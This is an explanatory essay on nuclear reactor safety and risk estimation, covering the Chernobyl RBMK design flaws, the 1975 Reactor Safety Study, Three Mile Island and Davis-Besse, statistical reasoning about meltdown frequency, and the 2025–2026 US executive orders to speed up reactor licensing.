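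The appeal to operating experience is closer to evidence about safety because it relies on a base rate. However, most of the foreign reactors Petrosyants counted were of other designs, and the Soviet part of the record was unreliable. According to Medvedev, officials filtered accident reports so thoroughly that even people who ran nuclear plants got only fragments. In private, Aleksandrov was less confident than his 1974 speech suggests. A year before Chernobyl, he told a meeting at the power ministry that God was still sparing them a "Pennsylvania", meaning an accident like the one at Three Mile Island in 1979.

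Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident who had helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote a preface to Medvedev's account. He called nuclear power indispensable to humanity, but only under conditions of "practically complete safety". He thought this meant an international law requiring reactors to be underground. In the Sakharov Foundation's *Chernobyl*, he advised worried citizens to stop trying to ban nuclear power and to demand that it be safe. Sakharov therefore agreed with Petrosyants on the evaluative question but still regarded the physical safety question as open. Burying a reactor would mainly reduce the loss from an accident, L, with little effect on its probability, p.

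### The choice of the RBMK

Soviet planners who wanted nuclear power still had to choose a reactor. For Chernobyl they compared the RBMK with a gas-cooled reactor and with the VVER, which keeps its water under high pressure in a steel vessel. The RBMK had the worst engineering and economic figures of the three, but its equipment was easier to obtain. The ministries approved the gas-cooled design in 1968 and switched to the RBMK in 1969.

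This history comes from a Soviet commission led by Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl. The International Atomic Energy Agency published the commission's findings in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). Engineers call this volume INSAG-7, after the agency's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which wrote the main text.

Steinberg later told the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International that the government wanted nuclear power so that it could export more oil and gas. Soviet factories could not make enough steel vessels for the VVER, but they could easily supply the parts for an RBMK.

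### Why steam raised the power

In Chernobyl's Unit 4, water flowed up through about 1,660 tubes of fuel set in a stack of graphite 7 meters high and nearly 12 meters across. The graphite slowed the neutrons, so the water mostly absorbed them, and reactivity rose when some of the water turned to steam.

This effect depended on what else was in the core. A fresh load of fuel came with about 240 extra absorbers. With these in place, steam slightly lowered reactivity, and the void coefficient was −1.3 × 10⁻⁴ for each percent of the coolant's volume that turned to steam. As the fuel burned, operators took the absorbers out, which let them get more energy from the uranium. By the time the reactor reached its normal cycle of refueling, the coefficient was between +2.0 × 10⁻⁴ and +2.5 × 10⁻⁴, according to calculations made after the accident.

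The IAEA's advisory group reported that the designers had predicted in their documents that the coefficient would be negative in both conditions. Steinberg's commission reported instead that the designers had expected a high positive coefficient but had calculated that an RBMK would shut itself down if it lost all its water. Measurements soon gave reason to doubt that calculation. At the first Leningrad reactor, the effect of steam on reactivity went from −0.22 times the delayed neutron fraction with 211 extra absorbers in the core to +5.1 times with 32. Engineers often measure reactivity in multiples of this fraction, written β, because a reactor becomes prompt critical when its reactivity reaches one β.

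### How much steam it would take

The later calculations put the effect of losing all the coolant at +4β to +5β. Suppose that the reactor is exactly critical, that nobody moves the control rods, and that each percent of steam adds the same amount of reactivity. The share of the coolant's volume that must turn to steam to make the reactor prompt critical is then

β ÷ 5β = 20 percent, or β ÷ 4β = 25 percent

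The coefficients give the same result. Multiplying them by 100 percent gives a total of 0.020 to 0.025, or 4β to 5β if β is 0.005. This value of β is lower than the 0.0065 of uranium-235 because used fuel contains plutonium, which produces fewer delayed neutrons.

Boiling between 1 and 2 percent of the water by mass would be enough to fill a fifth of the volume with steam. At the reactor's pressure of about 70 atmospheres, steam takes up roughly twenty times the space of the water it came from.

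The assumption that every percent counts equally is only approximate. On the designers' curve, reactivity rose to 2β as the water became less dense, then fell below zero once the water was nearly gone. The peak comes at a density of 0.4 grams per cubic centimeter, when steam fills about half the volume. If reactivity rises evenly up to the peak, it passes one β when steam fills about a quarter of the volume, which is almost the same answer as before. A reactor that was safe both full of water and empty could therefore still have exploded at densities in between. Anatoly Dyatlov, who was the deputy chief engineer at Chernobyl, pointed out in Nuclear Engineering International in 1995 that the designers had considered only the two ends of the curve.

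The example also leaves out the fuel, which absorbs more neutrons as it heats up. By the designers' figures, the fuel would have to become about 400 °C hotter to cancel one β. The advisory group wrote that in normal operation this effect outweighed that of the steam, so a rise in power reduced reactivity overall. Dyatlov disputed this, and measurements in the same volume gave him some support. With a void effect of 5β, the overall feedback was slightly positive even above half power.

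Everyone agreed that low power was worse. Dyatlov explained that an extra megawatt of heat changes the density of the water much more when there is little steam in the tubes. Yet the designers had not calculated the coefficients below half power, and they set no minimum operating power for the reactor.

### Rods that first added reactivity

A reactor with this feedback needs a fast and reliable emergency shutdown. The RBMK had 211 control rods, all but 24 of which entered from above. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging beneath the absorbing part. When operators withdrew a rod, the graphite followed it up and kept water from filling the space. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so this increased the reactivity gained by withdrawing each rod.

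When a rod was fully raised, its graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 meters of water above it and 1.25 meters below. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed out the water below, which had been absorbing neutrons at the bottom of the core. At 0.4 meters per second, this took about three seconds. Meanwhile, the absorbing part of the rod was entering at the top. Whether the scram at first lowered or raised the power therefore depended on how the neutrons were distributed and how many rods started from the top.

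The control rods took 18 seconds to insert fully, because they had to push through water in narrow channels. Fermi's safety rods in Chicago had taken about two seconds. The original RBMK design of 1965 had absorbers as long as the core and 68 rods reserved for emergencies. By the time of Unit 4, most absorbers were 5 meters long and there were 24 emergency rods.

The operators tracked the position of the rods with a number called the operating reactivity margin, roughly the number of fully inserted rods that would have the same effect as all the partly inserted ones. The rules required a margin of 26 to 30 at full power and an immediate shutdown at 15. Studies after the accident found that with a margin of 30, the scram quickly lowered reactivity by a large amount. With 15, it lowered reactivity by less than one β in the first six seconds, and with 7 it raised reactivity for the first eight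 seconds.

The operators did not know that. They understood the margin as a reserve for keeping the power even across a very wide core. The computer that calculated it was about 50 meters from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to collect and process some 4,000 readings. No alarm sounded when the margin fell too low, and the reactor did not shut down automatically.

### The night of April 25 to 26

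The staff were testing a safety measure. If the plant lost its outside power supply, the cooling pumps would need electricity until the diesel generators started, and engineers hoped to get it from the turbine as it slowed down. Unit 4 had gone into service in December 1983 without passing this test.

The delays that night mattered because of xenon-135, a fission product that strongly absorbs neutrons and builds up after a reactor's power drops. To keep the chain reaction going, the operators had to pull out more control rods, which reduced the margin. The table follows the IAEA's published chronologies.

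| Time | Heat output (megawatts) | Margin (rods) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 25, 01:06 | 3,200 | 31 | Operators start to reduce power |
| 07:10 | 1,500 | 13.2 | Margin is under the limit of 15 |
| 14:00 | about 1,500 | – | Kiev grid controller asks for a delay; staff disconnect the emergency cooling |
| 23:10 | about 1,500 | 26 | Operators resume the reduction |
| April 26, 00:05 | 720 | – | Power continues to fall |
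| 00:28 | 500, then 30 | – | Power collapses during a change of control system |
| 01:03 | 200 | – | Operators have steadied the power |
| 01:22:30 | 200 | 8 | Last record of the rod positions |
| 01:23:04 | 200 | – | Turbine valves close and the test begins |
| 01:23:40 | about 200 | – | An operator presses the emergency button |
| 01:23:43 | over 530 | – | Alarms for high and fast-rising power |
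| 01:23:49 | – | – | Signal that a fuel tube has burst |
| 01:24 | – | – | Severe shocks; the rods stop partway down |

Some of these figures are less certain than they look. The reading of 13.2 left out twelve automatic rods. Nobody in the control room had a current value for the margin. The figure of 8 was calculated at another plant after the accident, and a second group of Soviet experts put the margin between 6 and 8.

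Investigators never settled why the power collapsed at 00:28. The test program called for at least 700 megawatts, but Dyatlov, who had written it, decided to go ahead at 200. All eight main pumps were running by then, so the core held hardly any steam and the water was within a few degrees of boiling.

For the first 36 seconds the test went quietly. The flow of water fell by 10 to 15 percent as four of the pumps slowed, and the automatic controls compensated for the slight increase in steam. Then an operator pressed the AZ-5 button, which sent the control rods into the core. Steinberg's commission could not establish why he pressed it. Dyatlov, who was in the room, wrote that everyone was calm and simply wanted to shut the reactor down at the end of the work.

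Xenon had collected in the middle of the core, so the top and bottom halves behaved almost like two separate reactors. As the rods came down, they suppressed the reaction in the upper half, while the graphite pushed water out of the lower half and the power there surged. In the commission's reconstruction, some of the fuel overheated and broke apart, its heat turned the surrounding water to steam, and the void effect then spread the surge through the whole core. The space around the core could vent the steam from at most two burst tubes. When more burst, the pressure lifted the 2,000-ton cover and jammed the rods.

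The later part of this account is not based on calculations, and the calculations for the first few seconds give different results. In three Soviet computer models, the rods raised the power, but the peak ranged from 3.5 to about 80 times the starting level. None of the models reproduced the alarms that came three seconds after the button was pressed. In one study, changing the initial distribution of power by 20 percent roughly doubled the surge.

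For these reasons the advisory group called the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor" and left open what had started the surge. It also asked whether the answer mattered, since a failed pump or a burst tube might have set off a similar accident. An engineer trying to prevent another explosion has to deal with all of these causes, whichever one started this surge.

### Warnings from Leningrad and Ignalina

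On November 30, 1975, an accident at the first Leningrad reactor damaged fuel and released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in one tube. A government commission the following year was more worried about the design. It wanted a faster emergency system to counteract the reactivity from steam, and Dyatlov adds that experts also recommended a lower void coefficient and different control rods. Plant operators elsewhere did not learn the real causes. Fuel failed at Chernobyl's Unit 1 in 1982, which also led to few changes.

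Engineers discovered the rods' initial effect in late 1983 through measurements during the start-up of an RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania, and found it at Chernobyl's Unit 4 in the same weeks. That December the Kurchatov Institute warned in a letter that a scram at reduced power might add reactivity, and that a closer analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. It proposed redesigning the rods and, in the meantime, limiting how many of them operators could withdraw completely.

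The design bureau told the plants in February 1984 that it intended to set such a limit, at 150 rods. Even that limit would have allowed a margin of only three to five. It never entered the operating rules, and nobody changed the rods. According to the IAEA's advisory group, many believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise, but they did "in almost every detail" in April 1986.

These warnings provided evidence about this particular reactor, which the public assurances lacked. They identified the two feedbacks that later destroyed the reactor. No one could tell from them how likely an explosion was, but they were enough to show that the existing safety analysis was wrong.

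### From the operators to the design

In August 1986 a Soviet delegation led by Valery Legasov, Aleksandrov's deputy at the Kurchatov Institute, explained the accident to an IAEA meeting in Vienna. The delegation blamed an "extremely improbable combination" of rule violations by the staff. It mentioned the positive void coefficient but did not reveal the control rods' role in the accident. The IAEA's advisory group found the explanation plausible and based its first report, INSAG-1, on it.

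Some Soviet experts already knew that the reactor's design was at fault. On May 1, five days after the explosion, Vladimir Volkov of the Kurchatov Institute had written to Aleksandrov that the cause was the design of the core and not the actions of the operators. In June Aleksandrov chaired two meetings of a government scientific council, which, in the words of Steinberg's commission, reduced the causes "exclusively to personnel errors". Western analysts then worked out part of the cause themselves. They found it hard to reproduce the power surge with steam alone, so they looked for another contributor and identified the control rods. Soviet experts admitted the rods' effect in 1987.

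INSAG-7 revised most of the charges against the operators:

| Charge in 1986 | Finding in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which was forbidden | No such rule existed, though it should have |
| They ran all eight pumps | No document forbade it, but some flows were above the limit |
| They disconnected the emergency cooling | The chief engineer had approved it, and it did not affect the accident |
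| They blocked a turbine signal that would have saved the reactor | The procedures required this, and the signal might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| They let the margin fall below 15 rods | True, and more dangerous than anyone had told them |

The advisory group mainly concluded that the reactor's physical characteristics had made the instability possible. It still considered some of the staff's actions "most ill judged", above all the decision to change the test on the spot when the reactor was in a very different state from the one they had planned for.

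Dyatlov still thought this was unfair. He had suffered burns and a large dose of radiation in the accident and then spent almost four years in prison, so he had personal reasons to blame the designers. He objected that the scram had caused the explosion outright, that the staff had no way to detect the danger, and that he had chosen 700 megawatts for reasons unrelated to safety. He also tried to show that the low margin had made little difference. By his figures, going from 15 rods to 8 added only 0.14 percent to a void effect that was already 2.5 to 3 percent.

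The margin also determined what the scram did in its first seconds. Dropping from 15 rods to 7 was enough to make the scram increase reactivity at first instead of weakly reducing it. The operators' breach of the limit probably mattered, but it is hard to blame them for the size of the consequences, since the designers had presented the limit as a way to keep the power even. Psychologists who studied the staff found them fairly typical of staff at Soviet nuclear plants.

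Aleksandrov defended the reactor four years after the accident, in an interview with Beletskaya (1990), *Former Academy President Aleksandrov on Chernobyl, Sakharov*. He agreed that the design had flaws, but he compared the operators to a motorist who turns the wheel the wrong way and crashes: "The unskilled driver is to blame." Steinberg described a driver who hits the brakes and finds that the car speeds up, a comparison that fits the evidence better.

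Aleksandrov also asked why, out of fifteen reactors of this type, the one at Chernobyl had exploded and not one at Leningrad. Leningrad had already had an accident in 1975. If fifteen reactors share a defect that appears only in rare conditions, one would expect fourteen to survive for some time. Dyatlov recalled that operators had occasionally seen unexplained high-power alarms just after a scram and had taken them for false signals.

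In the same interview, Aleksandrov told Beletskaya that nobody at his institute had known about the experiment, which may well be true. The institute had known about the rods for more than two years, though this does not prove that Aleksandrov had read its letter. He also said that giving up nuclear power would be disastrous for mankind and that, with proper care, it was safer than burning coal or damming rivers. These general claims do not help to decide whether the operators or the reactor had failed.

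### The changes after the accident

Soviet engineers announced their main changes less than a month and a half after the explosion, while the council under Aleksandrov was still blaming the staff. They put 80 to 90 extra absorbers into each remaining RBMK and began using more highly enriched uranium to compensate. This cut the effect of losing all the coolant from about 5β to about 1β. They raised the normal margin to between 43 and 48 rods, with a shutdown at 30, and displayed the margin in the control room. They also banned steady operation below 700 megawatts.

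New control rods left no column of water below the graphite for it to displace, and they reached the bottom in 12 seconds instead of 18. Tests at Leningrad and Ignalina in 1987 and 1988 confirmed that a separate system of 24 fast rods could remove more than 2β of reactivity in under 2.5 seconds. When Soviet experts reran their models from the same starting conditions with the new parameters, the reactor shut down quickly enough.

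On the same assumptions as in the earlier example, the reactor would now become prompt critical only if all of the coolant turned to steam, whereas a fifth or a quarter was enough before. Even then, the fast rods could remove twice the added reactivity.

The changes left some safety weaknesses in the RBMKs. Six of the older units still had no strong compartments to contain a release from a large broken pipe, and the planned replacements for the steam vents could handle only nine or ten burst tubes out of more than 1,600. Steinberg has since said that nobody checked the claim about nine tubes by experiment.

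Petrosyants could have given the same speech about the reactor with the old rods and the reactor with the new ones.

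## American reactors, the 1975 risk study and Three Mile Island

Some American opponents of nuclear power in the 1970s also argued that cheap, abundant energy would be bad for the world however safely a plant produced it, an objection that applied equally to every reactor. People usually cite two quotations for this view. As the newsletter Slow Boring words them, the ecologist Paul Ehrlich compared cheap energy to "giving an idiot child a machine gun", and the energy analyst Amory Lovins said that finding a clean, abundant source would be "a little short of disastrous".

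### Objections to abundant energy

Ehrlich's remark comes from an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter, in the issue headed *American Physical Society Reports on Light-Water Reactor Safety* (F.A.S. Public Interest Report, 1975). Before making it, he supposed "for the sake of argument" that engineers had removed practically every direct nuclear hazard. He worried that people would use the power to pave and exploit "every last bit of the planet" until the ecosystems they depend on collapsed. The newsletter's editors pointed out that he would evidently have to oppose cheap solar power too.

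In Mother Earth News' *Plowboy interviews Amory Lovins*, from 1977, Lovins was answering a question about nuclear fusion, not existing reactors. He said that even if fusion turned out to be clean, people would lack the discipline to use it with restraint. His words were "little short of disastrous", which is stronger than the usual misquotation.

Both men were answering the evaluative question, and Ehrlich came close to saying so when he set the hazards to zero. Neither his argument nor the benefits of electricity can show whether a reactor will melt down.

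Other critics did discuss the reactors themselves. The physicist Henry Kendall told a congressional subcommittee in 1975 that nobody had tested the emergency cooling systems of American reactors under the conditions they were meant for, and that regulators relied on unverified computer predictions instead. Engineers could check that claim, and it was directly relevant to p.

### The Reactor Safety Study

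In an American commercial reactor, water both cools the fuel and slows the neutrons, so losing the water stops the chain reaction, whereas at Chernobyl it sped the reaction up. Even after the reaction stops, fission products in the fuel keep releasing heat, at first a few percent of full power. This decay heat is enough to melt the core unless pumps keep water moving over it.

Government scientists estimated in 1957 that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a poll of experts put the probability of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor per year, and the Atomic Energy Commission admitted that nobody knew the true figure or ever would.

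In 1972 the Commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to calculate it. About 60 people worked on the problem for three years. They modeled two plants in detail, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the results in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known by its report number, WASH-1400.

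Rasmussen's team used event trees, which work forwards from an initial failure and branch at each safety system according to whether it operates. Fault trees, like the one for the boiler, supplied many of the probabilities at the branches. If the pipes around the core leak, for example, emergency pumps must first inject fresh water. When that supply runs low, operators must reset the valves so that the pumps recirculate the water that has spilled. If either step fails, the core melts.

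| | Small leak (½ to 2 inches across) | Large break (over 6 inches) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks per reactor per year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that injection fails | 0.9% | 2% |
| Melts from failed injection, per million years | 9 | 2 |
| Chance that recirculation fails | 0.6% | 1% |
| Melts from failed recirculation, per million years | 6 | 1 |
| Total melts per million years | 15 | 3 |

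The percentages here are the study's accident frequencies divided by its leak frequencies. Its own total for small leaks was about 20 per million years, because it combined uncertain figures statistically instead of adding them. Large breaks are slightly harder for the safety systems to handle, but small leaks happen ten times as often, so they cause more melting.

A blackout could also melt the core without any pipe breaking. The team expected a plant to lose its outside power 0.2 times a year. The backup pumps that feed the steam generators, which carry heat away from the core, would then fail 1.5 times in 10,000. Power would stay off for more than about an hour in a fifth of cases. Multiplying the three gives 6 melts per million years. With outside power available, the backup pumps would fail only 0.4 times in 10,000, because some of them needed electricity.

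Adding up all such paths, the study estimated the frequency of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an upper bound of 3 in 10,000. The central estimate was fifty times the old guess of one in a million. The difference came mostly from small leaks and from failures to remove heat after a shutdown, while the large pipe breaks that had dominated the safety debate contributed little. Human error, together with testing and maintenance, was an important cause of failure in about half of the safety systems. For example, recirculation after a large break could fail mainly because operators might set the valves wrongly.

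The study was more reassuring about the harm a meltdown would do. It estimated that a typical meltdown would kill nobody within a year, because a disaster would also require a large release of radioactivity, bad weather and a crowd downwind. Its summary reported that 100 reactors were about as likely as a meteorite to kill 1,000 Americans, with a chance of one in a million per year. That comparison counted only early deaths, not cancers that would appear decades later. The team left the question of acceptable risk to "a broader segment of society".

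### The Lewis committee

Physicists objected to the study's numbers before the final version appeared. The F.A.S. Public Interest Report recounts that an American Physical Society panel had no confidence in the absolute probabilities in the 1974 draft. For one severe accident, Kendall raised the draft's estimate of 300 fatal cancers to between 10,000 and 20,000.

In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis. Its report, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues' *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, appeared in September 1978. The committee praised the use of event trees and fault trees but, according to a later history by the Commission, called some of the calculations "indefensible" and complained of the "soothing tones" of the summary. It also found that Rasmussen's staff had ignored or evaded some good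 criticisms.

The committee could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it was sure that the error bounds were, in general, "greatly understated". Lewis said on *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television program *The MacNeil/Lehrer Report*, that the findings might be right but nobody could measure whether they were.

Defenders of the study conceded that its error bars were too small. In *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, the consultants Science Applications, Inc., argued that the study's numbers were most likely too pessimistic by a factor of 12, but they also thought its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. Lewis and the industry therefore disagreed mostly about the central estimate. If both are right about the error bars, the 1975 summary made the risk seem much better known than it was.

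In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted the committee's findings. It withdrew any past endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable. It did not reject the method, and its staff could still use event trees where they had good data. About ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a small leak.

### Three Mile Island, March 28, 1979

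Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, had been in commercial service for three months when the accident began, just after four in the morning. The reactor was running at almost full power.

| Time from the first failure | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The pumps feeding the steam generators stop, and the turbine shuts down |
| 3 to 6 seconds | Pressure in the reactor rises and a relief valve opens |
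| 8 seconds | The control rods drop and end the chain reaction |
| 13 seconds | Pressure is low enough for the relief valve to close, but it sticks open |
| 2 minutes | Emergency pumps start automatically and inject water |
| 4½ minutes | Operators turn off one emergency pump and throttle the other |
| 8 minutes | An operator finds closed valves blocking the backup feedwater and opens them |
| 1 hour 14 minutes | Operators stop two of the four main coolant pumps, which are shaking |
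| 1 hour 40 minutes | They stop the other two, and the top of the core soon boils dry |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | Operators close a second valve in line with the relief valve, ending the leak |
| 3 hours 20 minutes | Emergency injection resumes and begins to cover the core again |
| 3 hours 44 minutes | About 20 tons of molten material pour to the bottom of the reactor vessel |
| 9 hours 50 minutes | Hydrogen burns inside the containment building |
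| 15 hours 50 minutes | A main coolant pump restores steady cooling |

A light on the control panel misled the operators about the relief valve. It showed whether the valve was receiving the electrical signal to open, not whether it was open. When the signal stopped, the light went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had closed. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, which should have made them suspicious, but the valve had been leaking for some time and they were used to high readings there.

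The operators reduced the flow of emergency cooling water because of another misleading instrument. No gauge showed the water level in the reactor vessel, so they judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor that normally holds a cushion of steam above its water. The stuck valve was at the top of this tank. As steam escaped through it and more steam formed in the reactor, water surged into the pressurizer, and the gauge showed too much water even though the plant was losing it. The operators had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without the steam cushion a small change could raise the pressure dangerously.

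For over an hour, the main pumps pushed enough steam and water through the core to keep it cool. When the pumps stopped, the steam and water separated, leaving the upper part of the fuel surrounded by steam. The zirconium tubes around the fuel reacted with the steam, releasing more heat and producing hydrogen. Nearly half the core melted. Engineers did not learn how bad the damage was until the 1980s, when they lowered cameras into the vessel.

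The accident supported the study's general findings about small leaks and human error. It also exposed a weakness in treating the steps as separate, as the simple tree for a leak does when it gives the loss of injection its own probability of 0.9 percent. At Three Mile Island the emergency pumps worked, but the open valve caused both the leak and the false reading that led operators to turn the pumps down. As with the boiler's shared probe, an analyst who checked only the reliability of each part would have missed the link.

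### Why little radiation escaped

The Reactor Safety Study treated every melt as complete because it had no reliable way to calculate a partial one. It predicted that the molten fuel would eventually get through the containment, the thick concrete building around the reactor. That prediction was too pessimistic for Three Mile Island, where water returned while half the core was still solid, and the molten material cooled at the bottom of the steel vessel without melting through it.

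The containment also survived the hydrogen burn, which raised the pressure inside to about 28 pounds per square inch, less than half of the 60 the building was designed to withstand. Most of the radioactive iodine stayed in the water and on surfaces inside the plant. Some radioactive gas, mainly xenon, escaped because pipes carried contaminated water to a neighboring building that was not airtight.

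The monitor on the plant's vent stack went off its scale, so investigators estimated the release partly from radiation meters around the site. They calculated an average dose of about 1 millirem for the two million people living nearby, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. No one outside the plant could have received as much as 100 millirems, roughly a year's natural background radiation. A commission appointed by President Jimmy Carter expected any extra cancers to be too few to detect.

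The owners still lost a reactor after three months of service and spent about $1 billion cleaning it up.

### The same failure at Davis-Besse

Eighteen months earlier, on September 24, 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Babcock & Wilcox had designed both reactors. At Davis-Besse, too, the feedwater failed, the water level in the pressurizer rose, and operators cut the emergency injection. After about twenty minutes they realized that the valve was open and closed the one behind it. The reactor had been running at only 9 percent power, so there was little decay heat, and the fuel was undamaged.

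Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues in February 1978 that in a reactor at full power this could have left the core uncovered by water and damaged it. He proposed new instructions telling operators when they must not reduce the injection, but the company had not sent such instructions to its customers before the accident at Three Mile Island. Carter's commission also found that relief valves of this kind had stuck open nine times before.

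Dunn's warning, like the Kurchatov Institute's letter about the RBMK's control rods, contained evidence about a particular design. By 1975 commercial and military reactors had run for almost 2,000 reactor-years without an accident that harmed the public. That record was a reason to expect such accidents to be rare, but the twenty minutes at Davis-Besse were better evidence of what would happen at its sister plant.

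The relief valve at Davis-Besse stuck open again even after the problem was known. *Your Book Review* (2023), an Astral Codex Ten essay on a history of nuclear risk assessment, describes a night in June 1985 when the plant lost its feedwater and the valve stuck. There were twelve separate equipment malfunctions. Two operators ran down to locked rooms in the basement and started the backup pumps by hand.

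### What one meltdown can test

American reactors of the types in the study had run for roughly 450 reactor-years by March 1979. At the study's central estimate of 1 melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one melt by then was about 2 percent. At its upper bound, the chance was about 13 percent. The accident was therefore unlikely on the central estimate, though events that unlikely do sometimes happen.

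The record is now much longer. American plants have accumulated around 5,000 reactor-years, still with one melted core. If accidents are independent and the frequency is constant, the Poisson formula gives the chance of seeing exactly one:

| Assumed frequency per reactor-year | Melts expected in 5,000 reactor-years | Chance of exactly one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.25 | 19% |
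| 3 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 3% |

One accident is strong evidence against the 1957 guess of one in a million, since it is about forty times more probable under the study's estimate. But it does little to distinguish that estimate from an upper bound six times as high, under which one accident is only 1.7 times as probable. A standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900, which is too wide to show whether the study was right.

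When other countries are included, the result depends on how core melts are counted. Reactors cooled with ordinary water, excluding the Soviet RBMKs, have run for very roughly 15,000 reactor-years worldwide. The study's estimate would predict 0.75 melts in that time. Four cores have melted, one at Three Mile Island and three at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. If the four melts were independent, the probability of a total that high would be less than 1 percent. But the three at Fukushima were not independent, because a single tsunami flooded the plant's backup generators. If they are counted as one accident, the probability of two or more accidents is about 17 percent. Rasmussen's team had not studied Japanese plants, and it had judged that floods added little to the risk in America.

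Rasmussen once read too much into a single event. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama checked for air leaks with a candle and set fire to the insulation around the control cables. The fire disabled two safety systems together for five hours. According to the F.A.S. Public Interest Report, Rasmussen argued that this confirmed his work. He had predicted that the two systems would be out together for 1 hour in 50,000, and they had now been out together for 5 hours in 300,000, or 1 in 60,000. The two rates are close, but if workers had put the fire out in one hour, the actual rate would have been 1 in 300,000.

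The frequency has probably not been constant either. After Three Mile Island, regulators changed control rooms, training and how plants shared news of failures. Astral Codex Ten reports that the rate of nuclear "events", most of them small failures, fell by more than a factor of four after the reforms that followed Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. A fifty-year average combines data from before and after these changes.

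### Deaths from nuclear power and coal

Nuclear power can be compared with coal by death rate, but not by core melts. Our World in Data, a research website based in Oxford, estimates that coal causes about 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity and nuclear power about 0.03. A reactor the size of Three Mile Island's produces one terawatt-hour in about seven weeks. Most coal deaths come from air pollution. The nuclear figure includes Chernobyl and Fukushima, where most of the deaths counted resulted from the evacuation, not radiation.

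Both numbers are estimates, and the nuclear one depends on how many cancers people attribute to Chernobyl. The website counts fewer than 500 deaths from that accident. Using 4,000, a common projection for the most exposed groups, would raise the nuclear rate to about 0.07, but coal would still be about 350 times as deadly. This is good evidence for a government to use when choosing between coal and nuclear power in general, and it counters the fear that reactors as a class are unusually deadly.

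It is weak evidence about any one design, because the rate is an average weighted by how much electricity each design produces. Imagine that one bad design supplies 2 percent of a country's nuclear electricity and causes 1 death per terawatt-hour, while all the others cause 0.01. The average is

0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0298

or about 0.03, the same as the real figure for nuclear power. The bad design is a hundred times as dangerous as the others, yet the technology as a whole looks about as safe as wind or solar power. The average also says nothing about a defect that has not yet killed anyone, such as the RBMK's control rods before 1986.

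People make the reverse mistake when they judge every reactor by one accident. Astral Codex Ten notes that American support for nuclear power fell from 70–80 percent in the early 1970s to below 40 percent after Three Mile Island. The accident was a good reason to worry about other Babcock & Wilcox plants, and about any control room where a light could show the signal sent to a valve instead of the valve's position, but a much weaker reason to worry about reactors without those faults. Unit 1 at Three Mile Island, from the same manufacturer, returned to service in 1985 with modified equipment and retrained operators, and ran until 2019 without a meltdown.

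## The American drive to build reactors faster, 2025 and 2026

On May 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed several executive orders meant to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. Reaching that target would take about 12 gigawatts of new reactors, or roughly a dozen large units, every year for 25 years. Trump wanted the power for national security, industry and the data centers that run artificial intelligence.

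Those reasons concern the benefit B, not the accident probability p. But Trump also made claims that people can check. He blamed slow licensing for the lack of new plants, which is a claim about how an institution works. He called the official model of radiation harm unsound, which is a claim about health science. He expected new designs to be safer, which depends on whether each design can keep its fuel cool when something breaks.

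### What the orders require

Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), gave the commission (NRC) nine months to propose a complete revision of its rules and 18 months, until November 23, 2026, to finish it. The new rules must require the NRC to decide within 18 months on applications to build and operate a new reactor, and within a year on applications to keep an old one running. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, so Trump told it to enforce these limits by capping its fees.

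He also told the NRC to reconsider two parts of its radiation policy. One is the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. The other is the rule that plants must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The order cut the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a body of independent experts, to the minimum the law allows, and required the NRC to consider the economic and military benefits of nuclear power alongside safety when it licenses a plant.

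A second order, *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025), concerned test reactors that do not sell electricity. The Department of Energy can authorize these without the NRC. Trump told the department to get qualified test reactors running within two years of a complete application, and to approve at least three reactors in a pilot program outside the national laboratories. The goal was for all three to reach criticality by July 4, 2026, the country's 250th anniversary.

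The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14299* (2025) cites the electricity needs of AI computing as part of the national-security case for reactors at military bases and federal laboratories. It gives the Army until September 30, 2028, to get a reactor running at a domestic base.

### Progress by December 2026

The pilot program beat its target. Four reactors became critical by July 4, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department Continues to Deliver on President Trump's Directive* (2026). The National Association of Manufacturers' *U.S. Reaches Nuclear Milestone on Nation's Birthday* (2026) lists them as Antares Nuclear's Mark-0, Valar Atomics' Ward 250, Deployable Energy's Unity and Aalo Atomics' Aalo-X. At least two of them started up at Idaho National Laboratory, despite the order's wording: Unity, according to Nuclear News' *The deadline arrives* (2026), and Aalo-X,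 according to POWER's *Executive Order 14301*.

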